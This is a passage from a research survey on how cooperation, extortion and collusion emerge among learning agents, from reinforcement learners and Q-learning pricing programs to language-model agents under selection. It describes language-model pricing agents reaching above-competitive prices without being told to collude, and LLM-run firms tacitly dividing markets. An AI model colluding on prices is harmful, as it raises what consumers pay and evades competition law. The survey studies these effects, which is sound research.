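Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, studied agents that learn by reinforcement instead of breeding. The agents don't choose partners themselves. A fixed rule decides after each round whether a pair stays together:

| Rule | The pair stays together | Outcome in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
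| Out-for-tat | only if both cooperated | A cooperating and a defecting cluster |
| Reverse out-for-tat | only if both defected | A cooperating and a defecting cluster |
| Always stay | always | Defection takes over |
| Always switch | never | Defection takes over |

An agent's strategy is a single number *x*, its probability of cooperating in each round regardless of its partner's earlier moves. Cooperating adds *b* to the partner's payoff and subtracts *c* from the agent's own. After a short series of rounds, the agent updates *x* by a policy-gradient method, which makes each move it tried more likely in proportion to the reward that followed. The learning rate sets the size of these updates, somewhat like selection strength, which sets how readily imitators respond to payoffs.

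Suppose half the population always cooperates, the other half always defects, and the learner plays two rounds. Under out-for-tat, a learner that cooperates in the first round keeps its partner if the partner also cooperated and gets a new random partner if the first one defected. Its chance of facing a cooperator in the second round is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 75%. If the learner defects in the first round, it always gets a new random partner, so the chance is 50%.

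Under reverse out-for-tat, cooperating also raises the learner's chance of meeting a cooperator next by 25 percentage points. A learner that cooperates always gets a new partner, who has a 50% chance of being a cooperator. One that defects stays with any defector it meets, which reduces the chance to 25%. Under the remaining two rules, the learner's move doesn't affect whom it meets next, so it gains nothing by cooperating.

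In general, the advantage equals the variance of *x* in the population, a measure of how much agents differ in their probability of cooperating. Over two rounds, the average benefit of cooperating rather than defecting is

$$b\,\text{Var}(x) - 2c$$

If all agents are equally cooperative, the variance is zero and changing partners is pointless. The largest possible variance is 1/4, in the half-and-half population above, so by this formula *b* must be more than eight times *c*. A longer series of rounds lowers this threshold, because a learner can benefit from a good partner for longer.

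Russell and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents with *b* = 3 and *c* = 0.1. In the runs summarised in the table, the initial values of *x* had a variance of 0.05, so the formula gives 3 × 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.05. On average, learning therefore moved agents slightly towards defection at first. The cooperating clusters must have started because of chance differences between agents.

Such differences arise because agents learn from only a few rounds. No payoff in this game is negative, so any move that earns something becomes more likely after an agent tries it, even if it was a poor move. Two agents with the same *x* can therefore diverge because they happened to try different moves. A higher learning rate makes these random steps larger. When Russell and colleagues started every agent at exactly 50% under out-for-tat, raising the learning rate was enough to spread the population out and produce a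 cooperating cluster.

The defecting cluster can persist even when cooperating would earn a higher payoff. An agent that almost never cooperates has little chance to discover the benefits of cooperating, and its average speed of learning is proportional to $x^2(1-x)^2$, where $x$ is its probability of cooperating. An agent that cooperates 1% of the time learns more than 600 times as slowly as one that cooperates half the time. When a population has two clusters, some agents may therefore not have found the best strategy.

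### Generous tit for tat and varied learning rates

Differences between agents can also support cooperation when everyone plays everyone else. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, studied learners whose strategies are each defined by two numbers, *p* and *q*. They call *p* reciprocity, the chance of cooperating after the other player cooperated, and *q* forgiveness, the chance of cooperating after the other player defected.

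Generous tit for tat always returns cooperation and forgives some defections. In the donation game, its values are

$$p = 1, \qquad q = 1 - \frac{c}{b}$$

With *b* = 1 and *c* = 1/2, it forgives half of all defections. This is the upper limit on forgiveness in Stewart and Plotkin's condition for robust strategies, because opponents would gain by exploiting a more forgiving player.

The limit follows from how a reactive player responds. Suppose an agent cooperates in an extra 10% of rounds. Its partner then cooperates in an extra 10% × (*p* − *q*) of rounds, where *p* and *q* are the partner's values. The agent gains by cooperating more if *b*(*p* − *q*) is greater than *c*, or

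$$p - q > \frac{c}{b}$$

Against generous tit for tat, the two sides are equal, so an agent earns the same whatever it does.

Each agent in the model calculates which small change in its own *p* and *q* would most increase its average payoff against the current population. It then takes a step in that direction, and its learning rate scales the length of the step. There is no chance in this process after the random starting strategies. In the main simulations, 2,500 agents had either the same learning rate of 0.2 or different rates between 0.01 and 0.39. With equal rates, everyone ended up defecting. With varied rates, the population approached generous tit for tat:

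1. In the random starting population, *p* and *q* are equal on average, so cooperating doesn't pay. All agents begin to lower both values, and the fast learners soon defect almost all the time.
2. The slow learners have changed little by then. Among defectors, their forgiveness is costly in nearly every round, but their reciprocity hardly matters because they rarely meet cooperation. They therefore lose their forgiveness and keep much of their reciprocity.
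3. Once no one forgives, the most reciprocal slow learners play almost like tit for tat. There are enough of them to make cooperation profitable, and other agents raise their reciprocity as well.
4. Among players close to tit for tat, *p* − *q* is greater than *c*/*b*, so forgiving also pays. Forgiveness rises until it approaches the level of generous tit for tat.

When forgiveness had disappeared, average reciprocity was higher in the population where all agents learned at the same rate than in the one with varied rates, but no agents in the uniform population had the very high values needed to start a recovery. Wolfe and Plotkin confirmed that this point mattered by switching the learning rates there. The varied population still became cooperative when its agents continued at the same low rate, and the uniform population still ended in defection when its agents continued at different rates.

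Wolfe and Plotkin also tested how populations respond to disturbance. They started 250 agents at generous tit for tat, then changed the strategies of a random share of them by small random amounts. The population recovered in all 500 simulations with varied learning rates and in none of the 500 with equal rates.

If all agents become slightly too forgiving, *p* − *q* falls below *c*/*b* and everyone gains by cooperating less. Agents with equal learning rates then move together, so none stays reciprocal enough to reverse the decline. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that recovery is impossible in this case if the learning rate is not too high. The proof covers only disturbances that move all agents to the same strategy, so the evidence for random disturbances comes from the simulations.

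Varied learning rates do not always lead to cooperation. Populations cooperated more often when the ratio of benefit to cost was higher. At some intermediate ratios they needed a wide range of learning rates to cooperate, and at some low ratios no amount of variation was enough. Population size mainly affected how predictable the outcome was. With 10 agents, the same settings could lead to cooperation in some runs and defection in others, while with 1,000 a sharp boundary separated the settings that led to cooperation from those that led to defection. Chance has more influence in a small group on the mix of strategies left at the crucial stage.

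Random errors in learning can serve the same purpose as variation in learning rates. When Wolfe and Plotkin added small errors to each learning step, a population with equal rates also reached strategies similar to generous tit for tat. Even with errors, about 99% of 1,000 isolated pairs ended in defection. As in the study by Russell and colleagues, cooperation needs a population whose members differ. But a high learning rate helped in that study by creating differences, whereas in Wolfe and Plotkin's study some agents have to learn slowly enough to preserve existing ones.

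The agents in this model know exactly how a small change would affect their payoff against everyone, whereas real learners would have to estimate this from a limited number of games. Wolfe and Plotkin also leave open what would happen if agents could use any memory-one strategy, in which case extortion might affect the stage at which no one forgives.

### Extortion

An extorter plays so that its opponent does best by cooperating, but the extorter gets the larger share of the gains. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) showed that a memory-one strategy can do this by enforcing a fixed relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does.

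For example, with the usual payoffs, the strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) guarantees that the extorter gains three times as much as its opponent, counting from the 1 point each gets for mutual defection. The next table shows how. The change is the extorter's chance of cooperating in the next round minus its last move (1 for cooperation, 0 for defection).

| Extorter's move, other's move | Chance that the extorter cooperates next | Change | Extorter's gain | Other's gain |
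|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 | 2 |
| C, D | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 | 4 |
| D, C | 7/26 | 7/26 | 4 | −1 |
| D, D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the change equals

$$\frac{\text{extorter's gain} - 3 \times \text{other's gain}}{26}$$

Over a long game, the changes must average zero, since the extorter's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling forever. The extorter's average gain must therefore be exactly three times the other player's. Against three simple opponents, the average payoffs per round are:

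| Other player cooperates | Extorter earns | Other player earns |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| Half the time, at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always | 3.73 | 1.91 |

The more the other player cooperates, the more it earns, even though most of the benefit goes to the extorter. A learner that follows its own payoff will therefore drift towards full cooperation. Press and Dyson conclude that the best response for an opponent that adapts in this way is to give in. The opponent could hold the extorter to 1 point by always defecting, but it would give up 0.91 points per round.

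Extorters do badly against each other. With the strategy above, both players defect forever after the first round of mutual defection. Strategies that enforce such a relation between payoffs are called *zero-determinant*. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) argues that they are unlikely to last in evolving populations, because they meet more of their own kind as they spread. They can be effective if players recognise opponents and play differently against their own kind, as *The Art of War* notes, but the 2012 paper predicts that other strategies will evolve ways around this recognition.

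### From extortion to cooperation

Extortion became relevant to machine learning because independent learners tend to end up defecting against each other. In 2017, Joel Leibo and colleagues had brought social dilemmas into deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error. Their agents played simple video games in which cooperating or defecting took a series of actions rather than a single choice. In one game, agents collecting apples could temporarily remove each other with a beam, and they learned to do so more often when apples were scarce.

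Independent learners, including most of the reinforcement learners in pricing studies, treat other agents as part of the environment. Opponent-shaping methods instead account for the opponent's learning. In the method that Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, an agent calculates how its behaviour will affect the opponent's next learning step. This requires assumptions about how the opponent learns, which fail if the opponent is making the same kind of calculation. Later methods avoid the calculation by training an agent over many of its opponent's learning steps, but they need one agent to learn quickly and the other slowly.

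*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary learners could reach cooperation without this machinery if they trained against varied opponents. The agents are small neural networks that take into account all previous rounds of a 100-round game. In each round, each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it loses 1 point and the defector gets 2.

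An agent plays half of its training games against another learner and half against a fixed memory-one strategy with randomly chosen probabilities. The agent doesn't know which kind of opponent it faces and has to work this out from the opponent's moves. A correct guess helps because different opponents call for different replies. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran thousands of tournaments with 195 strategies and found none that performed well across all conditions.

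Weis and colleagues trained agents with two methods. The first was advantage actor-critic, a standard form of reinforcement learning. In the second, which they designed, a network learns to predict how games will continue. Before each move, the agent simulates the next 15 rounds several times and shifts its choice towards the move with the better predicted result. With both methods, agents trained in the mixed pool learned to cooperate with each other.

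To explain this result, Weis and colleagues tested each step of a proposed mechanism separately:

1. They trained agents only against the random memory-one strategies. The agents learned to adapt within a game. When they met a particular fixed strategy, they moved towards the best reply over the first rounds, without any change to the network's weights. Researchers call this in-context learning.
2. They froze one of these agents and trained a new agent against it alone. The new agent learned to extort it by behaving so that the frozen agent cooperated more and received the smaller share.
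3. They took two agents that had learned extortion and trained them against each other. Within a game, each pushed the other towards more cooperation. Further training strengthened this tendency, until the agents cooperated most of the time.

The two extorters in the example above defect forever because their strategies are fixed and never cooperate after mutual defection. The learning agents, by contrast, keep adapting. An agent facing an extorter earns more if it cooperates more, so when two agents extort each other and both adapt in response, both cooperate more.

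The mixed pool combines all three steps in one population. Half of the agents' opponents are unfamiliar strategies, so the agents have to keep adapting within each game, and this adaptation makes them open to extortion by other learners. Early in training, the learners began games against each other by attempting extortion and then cooperated more. They mostly defected against fixed opponents that did not reciprocate. The random strategies never learn, so the pool stays varied no matter how similar the learners become.

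Removing either the varied opponents or the need to identify them led to mutual defection. In one test, agents trained only with another learner. In the other, they trained with the full pool but received information about the opponent at the start of each game, either a memory-one player's exact probabilities or a label for another learner. They still failed to cooperate, so varied opponents alone were not enough. An agent with this label can develop separate behaviour for games with learners. It has no need to test how its opponent responds, and its experience with the fixed strategies need not affect how it plays other learners.

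The evidence for the individual steps is stronger for the new training method than for the standard one. When Weis and colleagues repeated the steps with actor-critic agents, the new agent in the second step earned about 1.25 points per round, compared with about 0.9 under the new method. However, its behaviour was irregular and looked more like a complicated way of exploiting that particular opponent than like steady extortion. In the third step, pairs of actor-critic agents first moved towards cooperation, but some later returned to defection, depending on the random numbers used in the run. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training.

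They suggest that the same process could produce cooperation among foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many AI agents, because these models already adapt in context and train on varied data. The experiments support this only indirectly, because they used small networks in a two-player game with two possible moves, where an agent can identify its opponent's strategy within a few dozen rounds and each player can immediately punish the other.

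## Pricing algorithms that learn against each other

Firms that sell similar products face a version of the prisoner's dilemma. All of them earn more if prices stay high, but each can win customers by undercutting the others. Competition law mainly targets explicit agreements to keep prices up. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether programs that learn by trial and error would arrive at high prices without an agreement or any communication. The programs did, and economists still disagree about what the result means.

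### A market with two Q-learners

The programs use Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. Each program has a table with a value $Q(s,a)$ for every price $a$ it could charge in every state $s$ of the market. The value estimates the program's total profit from now on if it charges that price and then continues with the prices that look best. After each period, the program earns a profit $\pi$, observes the new state $s'$ and updates the entry it has just used:

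$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much weight new experience gets. The discount factor $\delta$ sets how much later profits count. At the usual value of 0.95, a profit in the next period is worth 95% as much as one now. Suppose an entry is 6.0, the program earns 0.32, and the highest value for the new state is 6.4. The term in brackets is 0.32 + 0.95 × 6.4 = 6.4, so with $\alpha$ = 0.15 the entry rises to 6.06. Learning is slow because each update changes only one entry.

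In each period, two firms with a cost of 1 per unit simultaneously choose one of 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. Firm 1 then sells

$$q_1 = \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

and firm 2's sales follow the same formula. The cheaper firm sells more but does not capture the whole market, and some customers buy from neither. The formula gives these profits per period:

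| Prices | Firm 1 earns | Firm 2 earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price, 1.47 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Both charge the monopoly price, 1.92 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Firm 1 charges 1.66, firm 2 charges 1.92 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

At the competitive price, neither firm can gain in the same period by changing its price alone. The monopoly price maximises their joint profit.

The state is the pair of prices from the previous period, so each program learns a memory-one strategy. There are 225 possible states, compared with four in the prisoner's dilemma, and the program's table has 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries, one for each combination of state and price. To fill the table, the program explores by choosing a random price with probability $e^{-\beta t}$ in period $t$. In the main experiment, $\beta$ is 4 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, so the program chooses at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods and 2%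 of the time after a million. A session ends when neither program's preferred price has changed in any state for 100,000 periods. Sessions took from about 400,000 to several million periods, depending on the amount of exploration.

Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by the profit gain

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per firm after learning, $\pi^N$ is the competitive profit and $\pi^M$ is the monopoly profit. Over a wide range of learning rates and exploration schedules, the average $\Delta$ was between 70% and 90%. In the main experiment it was 85%, and it fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. Early laboratory studies with people had often found collusion between two sellers but almost never among four. High prices also emerge when firms take turns to set them, as Klein (2021) found in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*,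 though with many available prices the programs increasingly settle into price cycles.

### A forced price cut

To find out why the programs did not undercut each other, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for one period after learning had finished, then let both follow their learned strategies. If both had been charging 1.78, the other program responded by lowering its price to about 1.54, almost regardless of the size of the cut. Prices then returned to their earlier level, usually within five to seven periods. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and the program that made it typically lost 3% to 4% of its discounted profits.

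Calvano and colleagues interpret this as punishment. Economists generally speak of collusion only if firms keep prices high because undercutting would provoke a costly response. Prices can also stay high because firms fail to notice that undercutting is profitable. Two further results support the punishment interpretation. After a small forced cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again, which would not be expected if prices were simply drifting back to their earlier level. Prices were also nearly competitive when the programs had no memory, and so could not punish, or when they gave little weight to the future. At $\delta$ = 0.35, for example, the profit gain was only 16%, and up to 12 percentage points of that could come from the gaps between the 15 available prices.

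### High prices without any threat

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, got high prices from programs that had no memory and ignored future profits. Their two firms sell identical goods at a cost of 2 per unit. All customers buy from the cheaper firm as long as it charges no more than 10, so competition should push prices down to just above 2. Asker and colleagues varied how much a program learns from each period and ran each version 100 times:

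| Estimates a program updates | Lowest final price | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the one for the price it charged | 5.06 | 8.34 | 10 |
| Also those for other prices, if they conflict with the rule that a higher price never sells more | 2.03 | 2.13 | 3.84 |
| Those for all prices, using the profit each would have earned | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.13 |

The initial estimates were all higher than any profit the firms could earn. Each price therefore earned less than estimated at first, and the programs kept trying others. If both charged the same price when their estimates for all other prices had fallen low enough, they stayed at that price. At a shared price of 8.34, each firm earns 3.17, but either could earn about 6.2 by slightly undercutting the other. A program that updates one estimate at a time can fail to detect this because it last tried the lower price when its rival was charging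 even less. Updating all the estimates corrects this error.

In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) replied that the high starting estimates caused the problem. They ran a similar market with a cost of 1 and a maximum useful price of 2, but with neutral starting estimates and random exploration. Programs without memory almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Programs with memory also priced competitively when they gave little weight to future profits, but earned over 80% of monopoly profits when they gave future profits a lot of weight. Calvano and colleagues therefore distinguish genuine collusion, which relies on punishment, from spurious collusion, in which the programs have not learned that undercutting is profitable.

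In the longer paper *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023) found that random exploration had only limited success in lowering prices. The two sides may disagree partly because they allowed different amounts of exploration. Asker and colleagues kept the high starting estimates and added random exploration for twice as long as their original programs had taken to settle. In the reply, each program made about 2,500 random choices among only 15 prices. Asker and colleagues also found that when programs have memory and value future profits, updating all estimates lowers prices, but not to fully competitive levels. They accept that threats of punishment explain part of the remaining gap, but calculate that a significant part is unrelated to punishment. Calvano and colleagues object that a program needs information about demand to work out what other prices would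 have earned.

Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza traced high prices to correlated learning, which they call spontaneous coupling. They used a prisoner's dilemma between programs without memory, which should learn to defect. While both defect, the estimated value of defecting falls until cooperating looks just as good. If the programs then switch at about the same time, each gets a higher payoff because the other is cooperating too. They can end up alternating between the two moves instead of settling on defection. This happens only if each program updates just the estimate for the move it made, so that its estimate for defection changes faster than its estimate for cooperation. According to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), Banchio and Mantegazza proved that updating both estimates together prevents the effect. In their reply, Calvano and colleagues add that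 it also disappears with more exploration or neutral starting estimates.

Other critics see incomplete exploration as the general cause of collusion. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites simulations in which Q-learners that explored enough did not collude. In the original simulations, however, profits were highest with extensive exploration and fell only when exploration lasted very long. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives mathematical conditions under which Q-learners keep charging high prices once experimentation stops, and a lower bound on the probability that such prices emerge.

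*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) argues that prices can rise when firms use reasonable algorithms that contain no threats, so genuine and spurious collusion may not be the only possibilities.

### Is the punishment strong enough?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the original experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs. Prices settled about two thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. At that price, the demand formula above gives two firms a profit gain of about 87%, close to the original result. The forced price cut produced the same response as in the original experiment and was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

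Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then switched learning off and tried other disturbances. When they forced one program to raise its price, the rival cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, just as it did after an undercut. Andréa Epivent and Xavier Lambin had reported this reaction earlier. Calvano and colleagues had replied that some standard punishment strategies also react to price rises, though they still found it puzzling that programs would learn to do so.

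In 914 pairs, all 225 possible states led back to the same prices or the same price cycle. These pairs would return after any disturbance, so a return after a forced price cut is weak evidence of a response to cheating. Calvano and colleagues had noticed the same pattern in 92% of their sessions, but took it as a sign that the programs had learned to restart cooperation. To see how much of the effect came from training, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled the tables of other pairs with random values. These pairs returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, after 14 periods on average. Trained pairs did so in 99% of trials, after about five periods, so training made the return faster and more reliable, but a return was common even without it.

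The most serious challenge concerns profits. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the most profitable plan against each frozen rival, allowing for the rival's reactions. On average, it earned 17.5% more than the learned strategy, and at least one firm could gain in every pair but one. Calvano and colleagues had reported that each program was playing a best response to the other in about half of their sessions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the original check only tested changing one price and then returning to the learned strategy. A firm that cuts its price once and then returns to that strategy takes part in the price war that follows. It can earn more by also adapting its later prices to the rival's reaction.

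The replication trained its programs for a fixed two million periods, with regular restarts. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs by the original stopping rule, the average gain fell to 10.4%, so longer training removed some of it. The gain also depends on the rival having stopped learning. A rival that was still learning would change its strategy as the other firm exploited it, and the other firm would first have to discover the rival's strategy. The learned responses seem to make a simple undercut unprofitable, but they fall well short of a strategy that makes every deviation unprofitable.

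### New partners and long training

Programs that learned to keep prices high together may not do so with new partners. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped the programs from learning and matched ones from different pairs, prices fell to 13% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. Calvano and colleagues had earlier switched partners too, but let the programs keep learning. Their profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

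The main objection in *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) is that firms would have no reason to use this software. Both firms would have to adopt the same Q-learning algorithm at the same time, with the same settings and price lists, even though the first alternative pricing rule den Boer and colleagues tried performed better. They argue that so much synchronisation suggests an explicit agreement. They also find that learning takes too long to matter for a firm's profits. In one of the original settings, programs needed 850,000 periods on average to learn, which is about eight years at one price change every five minutes.

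Calvano and colleagues accept that the time scale is an open issue but point out that prices start to rise long before learning ends and that firms can train software before using it. In their 2023 reply, they also cite work by Kevin Frick in which actor-critic programs learned to collude much faster. Training in advance would help less if a firm's real rival differed from its training partner, as the rematching experiments show.

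The number of available prices can matter too. Calvano and colleagues still found a profit gain of 70% with 100 prices instead of 15. In the 2026 replication, which used a fixed training time, prices rose only about a quarter of the way to the monopoly level with the larger set of prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso explain that the same amount of exploration has to cover many more states.

### Petrol stations in Germany

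In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) looked for effects of pricing software in a real market. Such software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but no public record shows which stations adopted it. The researchers therefore searched each station's price history for sudden, lasting changes (structural breaks) in patterns associated with algorithmic pricing. For example, a station might start changing its prices much more often. Most of the breaks occurred around the time the software became widely available, which supports using them as signs of adoption.

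Simply comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead, because a station might adopt the software for reasons that also affect its margin, the difference between its price and its costs. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues used adoption by the brand's headquarters as an instrument, because it affects whether a station adopts but should not depend on conditions at that station.

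Adopting the pricing software raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, Assad and colleagues found an increase only if both had adopted it. This suggests that the software weakened competition between stations. If it had only helped each station judge what its customers would pay, margins would probably also have risen at stations with no competitor and at those whose only competitor had not adopted it.

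But the study cannot show how this happened. The researchers inferred adoption from prices and did not observe the software, so they cannot tell whether it used Q-learning, another learning method or fixed rules. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* notes that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing. Higher margins for two adopters could result from learned punishment, correlated learning or rules that react quickly to a rival's price. Clark and Ershov (2023), in a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, add that a software supplier with several competing customers could coordinate their prices. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 reply that field studies typically cannot identify the mechanism behind high prices. The petrol-station results are evidence that pricing software can raise prices in practice,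 but they do not settle the dispute over the simulations.

### Language models that set prices

A firm that uses a large language model for pricing does not need hundreds of thousands of periods of training, because the model can follow written instructions from the start. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language-model agents set prices in a simulated market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. The agents reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and seemingly harmless changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went. The agents adapt in context by reading the market's history and their own earlier notes, so exploration schedules and one-at-a-time updates cannot explain the result as they might for Q-learners.

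Language-model agents can also limit competition without fixing a price. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which firms run by language models chose how much of several goods to produce. The firms had lasting memory, and they divided the market by specialising in different goods even though they could not communicate directly. *Institutional AI* uses the same setting to study ways of governing such firms. It also describes a 2026 study by Affonso in which online platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that together exploited the biases of language-model shopping assistants, which harmed consumers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) studies markets in which firms use different language models, a kind of variety that Calvano and colleagues had left for future research.

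Simulations could help regulators examine real software. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a copy of its market, which is impossible with human managers. The 2026 replication shows that a forced price cut would not be enough for such a test, which would also need forced price rises, unfamiliar rivals and better-planned deviations. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso add that separating programs that learned together would disrupt coordination, though the programs could learn to coordinate again with new partners. Den Boer and colleagues see little reason yet to suspect pricing algorithms in general, and would have authorities concentrate on software that carries out a cartel agreement or was designed to collude. Language models complicate that distinction, because an instruction can raise prices even if its author did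 not intend it to, and firms that keep their most profitable prompts may end up selecting for such instructions.

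## Populations of language-model agents under selection

Firms may unintentionally select among prompts by keeping the most profitable ones. Since 2024, researchers have also applied selection deliberately. They let language-model agents play a game, remove those with low scores, and create new agents from the instructions or advice of the rest. An early example is the donor game in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024).

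### A donor game over ten generations

Each generation has 12 agents, all running on the same language model. An agent starts with 10 units of a resource and writes itself a one-sentence strategy. Over 12 rounds, the agents meet in pairs and take turns as donor and recipient. A donor can give any share of its units, and the recipient gets twice that amount. No pair meets twice, so a donor benefits from giving only if other donors reward its generosity later. Each donor learns what share the recipient gave in the previous round and to whom, what that agent had given the round before, and so on for up to three rounds.

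After the game, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then modify those strategies to create their own. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations, with five runs for each of three models.

Donations compound, because recipients can later pass on what they receive. If all donors gave the same share in every round, agents would end up with these averages:

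| Share that every donor gives | Average units after 12 rounds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 19 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 75% | about 3,480 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

Final wealth therefore exaggerates differences in generosity. Agents that give 75% end up almost nine times as rich as agents that give 50%.

Average wealth rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell in all five runs with GPT-4o. Even with Claude, cooperation built up in only three of the five runs. First-generation agents gave away 50%, 53% and 54% on average in those three runs, and 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation needs a minimum level of initial generosity to build up, much as tit for tat needs a minimum share of the population to spread among defectors. But five runs are weak evidence for a threshold, especially when only three percentage points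 separate success from failure.

The strategies also became more elaborate. One first-generation Claude agent opened by donating 40% and then gave the average of the donations it could see. A tenth-generation agent opened with 62%, used a weighted average, and had a separate formula for recipients that had given less than 24%. It also had a rule for the last 14% of rounds, which it could never apply because agents didn't know how long the game would last. Like the unusable memory in Seth's simulations, this rule shows that greater complexity is not by itself evidence of adaptation.

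In a second experiment, donors could also spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. With this option, Claude populations ended up richer on average, although their agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters, or about four times in total across five runs. The threat of punishment may have helped, but the runs varied so much that chance could explain part of the difference. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up poorer.

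### Model releases and the missing control

In a shorter version published in 2025, Vallinder and Hughes call their design an idealised model of how companies release successive versions of GPT, Gemini or Claude, in which users give up agents that do worse than other people's and developers replace them with agents that build on what worked. The comparison is loose, because a new release usually has different weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training), whereas in the experiment the model stays the same and only the strategies change. Real populations also mix models from several companies and don't replace half their agents at once.

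A more serious problem is that the language model that rewrites the advice in the donor game may make strategies more or less generous regardless of who survived. Cooperation could therefore have risen or fallen without any selection. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. In Axelrod's genetic algorithm, by contrast, mutation flipped a letter at random and so did not favour cooperation over defection.

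There is also some sign of selection. In six generations of Claude's best run, the survivors had been more generous than the agents that were removed, compared with two generations of GPT-4o's best run. But Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge they can't rule out a bias in the rewriting. They had no neutral control, in which six random agents would survive instead of the six richest.

### A market with a neutral control

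In October 2026, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues included such a control in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Populations of 20 agents answer arithmetic questions with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. All agents run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differ only in their system prompt, the standing instructions an agent reads before each task.

Agents start with a balance of 1,000 and earn 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer costs 500. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but every token of output (a word or part of a word) costs 1. An agent whose balance falls below zero goes bankrupt. Claude then creates a replacement by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. It is told to vary the prompt but is given no hint about what is profitable.

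The neutral control has no payments. In every round, two random agents disappear, and rewritten copies of random agents' prompts replace them. The agents in all three conditions never learn the rules, receive no feedback and have no memory, so they cannot plan for the market they are in. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times:

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
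|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral control | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Accuracy fell sharply when the simulation penalised token use but not mistakes. Agents that wrote out their working used more tokens and got more answers right, so selection for short answers also selected for wrong ones. One evolved prompt began "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single founder.

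The control matters most for the market that fined mistakes. Even without selection, accuracy rose by 29 percentage points, about half as much as it did with fines. This drift was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but without a control, the whole rise in the market with fines would have been attributed to selection. The control may also overstate the drift, because it replaced two agents per round while the market with fines replaced only 0.74 on average, so prompts in that market were rewritten fewer times. Final accuracy was significantly higher with fines than in the control, but token use was not. The evidence from the market that charged for tokens is clearer, because selection there moved both accuracy and token use in the opposite direction to the drift.

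An agent's income in these markets doesn't depend on what the others do. The experiment is therefore a good test of selection but, like Axelrod's runs against eight fixed programs, involves little co-evolution.

### Inheriting an attitude or a constitution

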